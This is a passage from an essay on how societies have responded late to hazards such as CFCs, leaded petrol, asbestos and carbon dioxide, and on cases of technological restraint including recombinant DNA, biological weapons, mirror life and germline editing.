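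DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, asked the public to wait for evidence and promised to stop production if science showed that they endangered health. Many Americans did not wait and stopped buying spray cans. The United States banned CFCs from most sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. But most of Europe did little, and CFC use in refrigeration, foam and electronics cleaning kept growing. Estimates of the eventual damage also shrank in the early 1980s as chemists revised their models. DuPont largely gave up its search for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely.

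In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. At ground-level pressure, the ozone above the station would once have formed a layer about 3 millimetres thick, but by 1984 it would have formed one less than 2 millimetres thick. NASA's satellites had recorded the low values too, but the software had marked them as probable errors.

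In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research but set no limits. The Montreal Protocol followed on 16 September 1987, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. Scientists had still not settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and research aircraft based in Chile were then making the flights that would provide the strongest evidence. Negotiators therefore accepted large costs based on a theory that was well supported but unproven. In March 1988 an international panel blamed CFCs, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

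### Why the treaty worked

The cuts agreed in 1987 were too small to stop chlorine in the stratosphere from rising. But the treaty, as quoted in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), required members to reassess the controls at least every four years from 1990, using the latest science. A two-thirds majority could then tighten the limits on a listed chemical for everyone, without each parliament ratifying the change. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

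The treaty also made it expensive to stay outside. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell to them either. As more countries joined, those still outside lost customers and suppliers and came under more pressure to join. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives these trade rules much of the credit for near-complete participation. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. China and India stayed out until the London meeting set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay to convert factories in poorer ones. Every country has now ratified the protocol.

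Only a few chemical companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. They were also well placed to sell the replacements, first hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do hardly any. DuPont supported international limits in 1986, a year before the treaty. Substitutes became available partly because of the pressure to regulate CFCs. DuPont had shelved its research when it expected no regulation and resumed it when regulation looked likely. Electronics firms discovered only under pressure that they could clean many circuit boards with water instead of CFCs, or stop cleaning them altogether.

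The decisive advantage may have been that the United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion. If the United States had made the cuts alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost. Nearly all of that is the money value assigned to skin-cancer deaths avoided over many decades, so the total depends heavily on how those deaths are valued, but even a tenth of it would be more than six times the cost. The most common obstacle to cooperation is the one on Hardin's pasture, where each herder gains by adding an animal whatever the others do. On these figures, that obstacle hardly arose for the United States, the largest user of CFCs,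 because it lost by releasing them whatever other countries did.

### Recovery, and the world without a treaty

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery, because it also depends on the weather. The 2025 hole was the 14th smallest in 46 years of observations, according to NASA. The 2026 hole averaged 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, the seventh largest in 48 years, because an unusually strong polar vortex kept a larger area cold. NOAA reports that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels. It was also shallower than the worst holes. Fakti.bg's *The Ozone Hole over Antarctica Reached a Record Size* (2026) compares the 2026 minimum of 105 Dobson units above the South Pole, roughly a millimetre of ozone, with 92 in October 2006.

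Chlorine and bromine levels are better evidence because they do not depend on one season's weather. WMO reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

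University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* notes that the projected return of stratospheric chlorine to its 1980 level slipped from 2049 in the 2006 report to 2066 in the 2022 one. Part of the cause is that the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because experts in the 1990s expected only 0.5 per cent to leak and expected the use to decline. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimated the typical leak at 3.6 per cent and found that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. If the leaks continue at that rate, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover in about 2073 instead of 2066.

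Some producers have also cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, years after production was supposed to have stopped. Data from monitoring stations showed that at least half of the excess came from eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. The episode shows that the controls work when emissions are monitored, but governments are now less willing to pay for them. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million was new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The fund had received a record $965 million for the previous three years, and KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that countries would need at least $1.23 billion. Governments at the meeting also failed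 to agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

The HFCs that replaced CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 commits countries to cut them by about 80 per cent by 2047, and NOAA's 2022 assessment estimates that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. The world would have lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, when fair skin in a city like Washington would burn after about five minutes in the summer sun. In 2021 Paul Young and colleagues estimated that the warming effect of the CFCs themselves, together with damage to plants that would leave them absorbing less carbon dioxide, would have added 2.5°C of warming by 2100. Both studies assume that people would have watched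 the ozone disappear for decades and carried on. That is hard to believe, so the results are better evidence of how dangerous CFCs were than of what humanity would have done.

### Luck in the chemistry

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, thought humanity had been extremely lucky. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), he considered what would have happened if the chemical industry had built its products on bromine instead of chlorine. A bromine atom destroys roughly 60 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom. Bromine also does not need polar clouds to become active, because the compounds that would lock it away break up easily in sunlight. Crutzen concluded that the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, during the 1970s. Atmospheric chemists would probably have lacked the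 knowledge to identify the cause and the instruments to measure it.

Even a much smaller difference would have mattered. If emissions double every seven years, a chemical eight times as destructive does the same damage 21 years sooner. The ozone hole noticed in 1985 would have been there in 1964, ten years before anybody had thought about what CFCs do in the stratosphere.

Manufacturers had a commercial reason to prefer chlorine to bromine, because it is far more plentiful and cheaper. But its price had nothing to do with the ozone layer, so nobody had planned the margin of safety. Diplomacy deserves credit for what governments did between 1985 and 1992, but they had those years to act only because chlorine destroys less ozone, atom for atom, than bromine does, which nobody knew when Midgley's team chose chlorine.

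### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol took far longer to phase out than CFCs, even though countries didn't need a treaty to ban it. Most of the lead from an exhaust pipe falls near the road, so a government that banned leaded petrol protected its own citizens.

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and American public health officials were asking about the danger of leaded petrol in 1922, before it went on sale. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill after exposure to the additive, tetraethyl lead, at a refinery in New Jersey. New York City and several other places banned the fuel, and the makers suspended sales. At a federal conference in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson described the dilemma that Collingridge would set out half a century later. He predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in use nearly everywhere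 before the public and the government recognised the danger.

A government committee examined 252 men over a few months, found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, and asked for further studies at public expense, but most of the studies that followed were the industry's own. For some forty years the leading authority was Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist paid by the lead additive companies. Kehoe found lead in people who had little contact with petrol and concluded that it was natural and harmless below a threshold. He also held that critics should have to prove harm before anyone restricted the product. This favoured the companies because they financed nearly all the research that could have supplied the proof.

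Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had used lead to measure the age of the Earth, refuted Kehoe's argument in 1965. His samples kept picking up lead from the laboratory air, which made him suspect that the whole environment was contaminated. He calculated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead, which meant that the people Kehoe had used for comparison were contaminated too.

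Even this did not end the use of lead in petrol by itself. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust gases, and car makers met the limits with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so most new American cars needed unleaded petrol from the 1975 models onwards. The switch to unleaded petrol then provided the missing evidence about health. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent, closely following sales of leaded petrol. In 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to remove about 90 per cent of the lead still in petrol.

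Many poorer countries went on using leaded petrol for decades. Innospec, a company that made the lead additive in England, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. A United Nations campaign begun in 2002 persuaded the remaining countries to switch, and Algeria, the last of them, ended sales in July 2021. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of between two and three points.

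Lead was added to fuel to stop engines knocking, but there had been other ways to do this. Midgley had experimented with alcohol, but anyone could make alcohol, whereas General Motors could patent the use of tetraethyl lead. DuPont could switch from selling CFCs to selling HFCs, but the Ethyl Corporation, founded to sell the lead additive, had no comparable replacement.

### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers' health and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope, like glass. Other inspectors repeated the warning, with little effect. In 1930 a government study by Edward Merewether and Charles Price found lung scarring in about two-thirds of asbestos textile workers with twenty or more years in the job.

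Britain introduced dust controls the following year, but they covered only some factory processes and not the much larger number of people who installed or removed asbestos in ships and buildings. The evidence about cancer came slowly. Richard Doll showed in 1955 that men with long exposure had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1960 Christopher Wagner and colleagues described 33 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, in South Africa, nearly all of them linked to asbestos. Some of the patients had never worked with asbestos but had lived near the mines. Britain did not ban the last type, white asbestos, until 1999, and the European Union's full ban took effect in 2005.

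Mesothelioma usually appears between twenty and fifty years after exposure to asbestos. If one company had cut dust in 1960 and another had done nothing, their death records would have looked much the same until about 1980. This makes asbestos a very clear case of harm too delayed for a market to prevent. Workers also died of lung diseases that doctors could blame on tuberculosis or smoking, and some American manufacturers kept unfavourable research from being published from the 1930s onwards. Asbestos is cheap and does not burn, so it probably saved some lives too, which made it easier to defend.

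Lawsuits put pressure on asbestos manufacturers that the early science had not. American courts began to hold them liable to insulation workers in 1973, and Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with thousands of claims against it. In Europe, trade unions and television documentaries pushed governments to act. In the United States, a court overturned most of an EPA ban in 1991, and the agency did not ban white asbestos until 2024, when it gave some users up to twelve years to stop.

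World asbestos production has fallen by roughly three-quarters from its peak of nearly 5 million tonnes a year in the 1970s, but Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil still mine it. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to exposure at work. Exporting countries have repeatedly blocked a proposal to list white asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention, although listing would only require exporters to get the importing country's consent. They can do this because the treaty lets a few governments stop a listing, whereas the Montreal Protocol allows limits to be tightened by majority vote.

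### Carbon dioxide

Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by several degrees, but he thought this would be pleasant. In 1965, President Johnson's scientific advisers warned of harmful changes. A fairer starting point for measuring the delay is 1979, when a US National Academy of Sciences panel under Jule Charney reviewed the models and estimated that a doubling would bring 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming. Later research has narrowed that range without overturning it. Annual emissions from fossil fuels have roughly doubled since 1979.

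The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects fossil emissions of 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, a fall of 0.4 per cent. Part of the fall comes from the conflict with Iran, which reduced oil use but will probably not have a lasting effect. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles met two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. Total emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, rose from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

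The researchers calculate that people can emit only another 150 billion tonnes, less than four years' worth at the present rate, if warming is to stay within 1.5°C. According to Dir.bg's *СО2 ще продължа да нараства, въпреки намаленото замърсяване от изкопаеми горива* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, the United Nations estimates that greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035 to meet that goal by the end of the century. If governments did everything they have planned, emissions would fall by 15 per cent at most. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected warming of about 2.8°C this century under existing policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept all their pledges. Ten years earlier, it had projected 3 to 3.5°C.

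Some causes of the delay in cutting carbon dioxide were the same as for lead. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023 that scientists at the oil company Exxon had forecast global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain it was. But cutting emissions would have been an enormous task even if the oil industry had been honest. In the late 1980s factories made roughly a million tonnes of CFCs a year. Fossil carbon dioxide emissions are tens of thousands of times as large and come from almost everything people do with energy, so an agreement among a few chemical companies could not have solved the problem.

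The incentives to cut carbon dioxide are also worse. Sunstein compares the ozone figures with an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first climate treaty with binding limits, would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. Economists have since raised their estimates of climate damage a good deal, but better figures would not remove the underlying difficulty. If a country spends $50 to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide that would do $190 of damage worldwide, the world gains $140. But a country that suffers a tenth of the damage saves itself only $19, so it loses $31 by acting alone. Kyoto had nothing like Montreal's trade rules to change those incentives, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target. The European Union now charges importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them,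 which is a modest step toward trade rules like Montreal's.

Cheaper substitutes have so far done more than any treaty to limit carbon dioxide emissions. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s, after Germany and other governments subsidised buyers and Chinese factories learned to make panels in huge numbers. As with CFCs, policy helped to create the alternative that later made stronger policy easier. Once solar power costs less than coal, a government can choose it out of self-interest alone. But some uses of fuel have no cheaper substitute yet, and owners of existing power stations have little reason to close them early.

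### A collection of late responses

The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* found a wider pattern. Its first volume (2001) has fourteen case studies, including X-rays, asbestos and mad cow disease, and its second (2013) adds leaded petrol, tobacco and many others. Officials repeatedly took the lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety when nobody had looked very hard. They ignored what workers and local people had seen, and they measured the cost of action more carefully than the harm from delay. The link between asbestos and mesothelioma was already plausible in 1965, and the asbestos chapter cites a Dutch estimate that a ban that year, instead of in 1993, would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims.

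The first volume, a collection of late responses, includes a chapter by Farman on CFCs, even though the response to them was the quickest of the four. The CFC case supports one of the agency's main recommendations, which is to pay for long-term monitoring without knowing what it will find. The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s for other reasons, and a funding cut at the wrong time could have delayed the discovery of the ozone hole.

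The case studies help explain why responses were late, but they cannot show how often people ignore good warnings, because the editors chose mainly cases in which people had ignored them. The same twenty late responses could occur if people received 25 sound warnings and acted promptly on five, or if they received 2,000 and acted promptly on nearly all of them. A danger that a government removes early produces few victims and seldom gets a chapter. The cases also don't show how many alarms were false, which the second volume tried to count separately.

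People also had time to correct their mistakes with all of these dangers. Lead, asbestos and fossil fuels have killed millions, but the damage built up gradually, and enough people survived to study it and change course. Nielsen classes CFCs and climate change as serious but not threatening to civilisation. Suppose instead that each product had carried a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe every year from the first warning until decisive action. The total chance of catastrophe would have been about 12 per cent over the thirteen years that CFCs took, about 40 per cent over fifty years for leaded petrol, and 63 per cent over a century for asbestos.

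## Have societies given up a dangerous technology before it caused a disaster?

CFCs, leaded petrol and asbestos did harm before governments restricted them. Restrictions that follow harm would come too late for an invention whose first accident could end civilisation. The alternative is technological restraint, a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that people could pursue. Von Neumann doubted that rival countries would keep to such a decision.

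Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies how governments might control AI, finds history more encouraging. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the law site Verfassungsblog, he describes promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. A longer working list has about 160 candidate cases.

### Counting what nobody built

Maas defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least using, a technology, but many of the cases don't fit that definition strictly. Some are delays that nobody chose. Weavers worked for about five thousand years without the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Other causes include fashion, government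 orders, quarrels between officials, and earlier choices that drew money elsewhere. Quarrels delayed India's nuclear weapons and the first Soviet intercontinental missiles, but both countries eventually built them.

The cases relevant to survival are those in which people considered a dangerous technology and decided against it. Besides abandoned national nuclear programmes, Maas lists radiological weapons, weather warfare, exotic missile defences and a bomb far larger than any that exists.

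Maas argues that such lists are probably too short, because history books cover new weapons and failed treaties prominently but barely mention, if at all, weapons that nobody built. Historians may also misread the cases they do find, since people tend to assume later that a project a government dropped as too risky could never have worked.

Both biases are plausible, but others work in the opposite direction. For example, a country that secretly continues a programme can be listed by mistake as having stopped. Even if all 160 cases were genuine, they would not give a success rate, because nobody has counted the decisions to go ahead.

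### Feasible, wanted and given up because of the danger

A more basic objection is that people dropped many of these technologies because they didn't work, cost too much or had no use. Maas attributes the early decline of the electric car to drivers who found petrol engines more masculine, but the weak batteries of the time are a simpler explanation. The survey also includes Project West Ford, in which the United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals. It dropped the project only after finding that the needles worked, and by then communications satellites could do the job better.

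Maas accepts that cost and doubts about feasibility explain some cases, but argues that treaties, public pressure or concern about risk explain others. A case is weak evidence about whether people would resist a dangerous technology that worked and that they wanted unless it meets three conditions: people could have built the technology, somebody with the means to build it wanted it, and they gave it up mainly because it was dangerous.

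Radiological weapons would have made land unusable by scattering radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all worked on them, and the US Army tested some in the Utah desert around 1950. The weapons were feasible, but all three countries preferred nuclear bombs because the radioactive material was expensive, decayed in storage and came from reactors that could make plutonium instead.

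In 1954 Edward Teller proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, with a yield that Maas puts at 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It may well have been feasible, but it had little military use, because the area a blast destroys grows roughly with the yield to the power of two-thirds. The bomb would have destroyed only about as much area as a hundred 10-megaton bombs could, despite having the yield of a thousand. Even an air force that wanted to do as much damage as possible would have chosen the smaller bombs.

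Weather warfare fails the test for a different reason. From 1967 to 1972 American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to prolong the monsoon and turn enemy supply routes to mud, but nobody could show that this made much difference. The flights stopped in July 1972, soon after newspapers exposed them, and governments did not sign a convention against hostile changes to the environment until 1977. The convention therefore can't have ended this programme, though Maas writes that treaties ended such programmes. It may have discouraged later ones.

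AI Impacts, a research group that keeps a similar list, sets apart some plausible cases it has not investigated. One is Excalibur, a plan to shoot down missiles with X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions. Maas lists it among the projects the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments, but physicists disputed the test results, and the laser might never have worked as a weapon. Working out why people gave up a technology requires a detailed record of what they wanted and feared. Such records are unusually good for genetic engineering, biological weapons and mirror life.

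### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a relative of human gut bacteria. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, as well as experiments that would use DNA from animal viruses. The signatories could not enforce the moratorium, yet historians know of no laboratory that broke it.

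In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. Researchers could do the safest experiments with ordinary care. Riskier ones needed special laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. The scientists also agreed to put off a few experiments for the time being.

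Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, quotes the historian Luis Campos, who calls the Asilomar meeting, often held up as a model of scientists governing themselves, "incredibly messy and human". Nobel prizewinners argued on both sides, technical questions crowded out discussion of the people the research might affect, and work on guidelines began only after lawyers raised the question of liability. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules. Scientists who ignored them could lose their grants, so restraint no longer depended on conscience alone.

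The rules came under pressure almost immediately. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for rat insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and started again. Genentech, a young company, helped to make human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved the insulin as a drug in 1982. Private companies followed the NIH rules voluntarily. Congress considered several bills that would have required them to, but passed none.

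Meanwhile, experiments suggested that the laboratory bacteria were very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and that putting viral DNA into them did not make the DNA more dangerous. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1979 and exempted most experiments within a few years. Scientists have used the technique for half a century, and investigators have traced no epidemic to it.

Scientists paused recombinant DNA research because they feared an accident, even though the technology was feasible and many people badly wanted it. But the moratorium lasted only seven months, and the strict rules about three years. The pause was also easier than most because only a few hundred laboratories could do the work, a handful of agencies paid for it, and everyone expected to learn soon whether it was dangerous. The answer was reassuring, so we don't know whether the rules would have lasted if a product that drug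 companies were waiting to sell had looked unsafe.

### A treaty without inspectors

The United States began developing biological weapons in 1943. In the 1960s it ran large trials over the Pacific, which suggested that germs released from aircraft could reach people across a very wide area. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He ordered the armed forces to get rid of their stocks and confined research to defence.

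The weapons were feasible, but officials in Washington may not have wanted them much by then. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, which made them hard to use in battle plans, and nuclear weapons could already deter an attack. Nixon kept a stockpile of chemical weapons, which the army valued more. Danger also played a part in the decision. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that American research was helping to create a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. The United States therefore had a selfish reason to give the weapons up even if no other country did, much as it later had with CFCs.

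Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or keep germs or toxins except in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union was a permanent member, and Russia now holds its seat.

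The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and signed it, then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. By most estimates the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

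In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The American government suspected a weapons accident. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson found their account plausible. He changed his mind after the Soviet Union collapsed, when he and his colleagues were able to visit the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to stop. Russia has never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the United States government believes Russia still has an offensive programme.

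The United States and the Soviet Union both promised to give up biological weapons. The United States, which had already decided it did not need them, kept its promise. The Soviet Union wanted them and secretly broke its promise, so a historian listing abandoned technologies in 1985 could reasonably have included Soviet biological weapons by mistake.

Inspectors might have caught the Soviet Union sooner, but biological weapons are harder to police than missiles because the same equipment can grow germs for a vaccine or a weapon. Governments spent several years negotiating an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of its companies and defence laboratories. The convention still has some value. Almost every country belongs to it, no government openly claims a right to these weapons, and historians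 know of no large-scale use in war since Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War. The Soviet Union also could not use its biological weapons to deter anyone while it denied having them.

### Scientists who changed their minds about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses almost only left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Mirror life would be built entirely from the opposite forms. None exists, and existing life could not evolve into it by small steps, so it would have to be made in a laboratory.

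For a time, some scientists planned to build mirror bacteria. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the foundation gave $4 million that year to a team that wanted to design and build mirror cells. Chinese and European funders supported related work. Chemists had warned as early as 1992 that ordinary life would have no defence against such organisms, but the prospect of making them seemed too remote to worry about.

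Ornes describes how that changed. The chemists and the cell builders had not followed each other's progress, and John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who attended the 2019 meeting, recalled that no immunologist was there. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began to study the danger with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a programme on catastrophic biological risks. In February 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists to find a mistake in Esvelt's reasoning, and they couldn't. A larger group then tried to disprove the danger, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant.

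In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) that immune systems and natural predators might largely fail to recognise mirror bacteria. The bacteria might then spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in many plants and animals, including humans. Built-in safeguards would not be enough, because somebody else could remove them, and medicines could protect only a small part of the living world. Most of the group had at first been sceptical of the danger. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders not pay for attempts. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, since these cannot reproduce and may make useful drugs.

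Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. If that is right, this is a very clear case of scientists giving up a goal because of its danger. It is weaker evidence that scientists will give up something they are able to build, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in 2024, and most estimates put the first one 10 to 30 years away.

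Experts disagree about how much anyone wanted mirror bacteria. Jack Szostak, a Nobel prizewinner who signed the warning, told Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that researchers had once hoped to use mirror cells as factories for mirror molecules. He said better chemical methods had made that unnecessary, so the remaining appeal was the challenge. The World Health Organization also thinks chemistry could supply enough mirror molecules for medicine (*Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026)). But scientific advisers to the UK government write that chemists cannot yet make some promising mirror components at scale, and they consider this a key motive for developing mirror organisms. If they are right, there is still a commercial reason to develop them.

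Some scientists doubt the danger. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas put the threat at "about position 382 on my list". Critics also point out that some natural sugars on cell surfaces already come in both mirror-image forms, and that immune systems recognise both. Esvelt replies that nobody has seriously undermined the hypothesis, and that the remaining doubts are mostly about which mirror bacterium would be worst.

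Nobody can fully settle the question without making mirror bacteria, but researchers can safely test parts of the question. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland that the next thing to check is whether immune systems would detect the bacteria, and his centre has proposed experiments that would not bring anyone closer to creating mirror life. The case for waiting holds even if the warning turns out to be wrong, because even a small chance of a worldwide catastrophe outweighs the benefit if mirror bacteria offer little that chemistry cannot supply. That case would weaken if they turned out to be the only practical source of an important medicine.

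### From a warning to rules

Institutions have responded to the risks of mirror life faster than they did to those of asbestos or lead. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and officials at a new Asilomar meeting signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless research convincingly shows that the risks are not severe. Several foundations have refused to fund it, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Mirror Life* (9 March 2026) called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to agree on limits.

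The United States has gone further. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal agencies from funding research that makes biological agents more dangerous in specified ways. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to that category. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal money for up to five years. But according to another footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would need further legislation. The policy only strongly encourages institutions that receive no federal money to follow similar procedures, and the ban does not cover most purely computational research. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

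Experts met again in Singapore in late September 2026. One of the hosts wrote in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* that there was still no binding worldwide ban and that many of the restrictions did not cover privately funded work. The article also describes SpudCell, a synthetic cell that researchers in Minnesota assembled from non-living parts in 2026 and that could grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell was neither mirror life nor fully alive, but progress of this kind leaves less time to make rules, and powerful AI might shorten that time further.

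Scientists disagree about where a ban should begin. Adamala would stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that builds proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu thinks those steps are much harder and wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they could make drugs more efficiently. If Adamala is right, a ban on only the finished organism would not restrict researchers until they had done most of the work.

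Ireland reports that researchers have also suggested using the Biological Weapons Convention, which already forbids mirror organisms as weapons but allows peaceful uses and still has no inspectors. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, from the American policy institute RAND, argues that secrecy would be unworkable and destabilising, and that the United States has to involve China from the start. An agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. Soviet officials' assumption that America was cheating is a good reason to take that advice.

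### One scientist who ignored the rule

Germline editing changes the genes of an egg, sperm or early embryo, so the resulting person can pass the change on to children. In 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee said that doctors should not make genetic changes that descendants would inherit (UN News, 2015). Many countries already banned the practice, and most scientists thought it was much too early to try. Then in November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He hoped to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019.

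Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and within days UNESCO reminded governments of its call for a moratorium (statement reposted by CSSP JNU, a science policy centre in Delhi, 2018). A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 countries prohibited the practice and none expressly permitted it. No further births have come to light.

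The norm probably recovered so well because few people had much to gain from breaking it. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have doctors test their embryos and implant a healthy one. But demand may be growing, since the American company Preventive announced in 2025 it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

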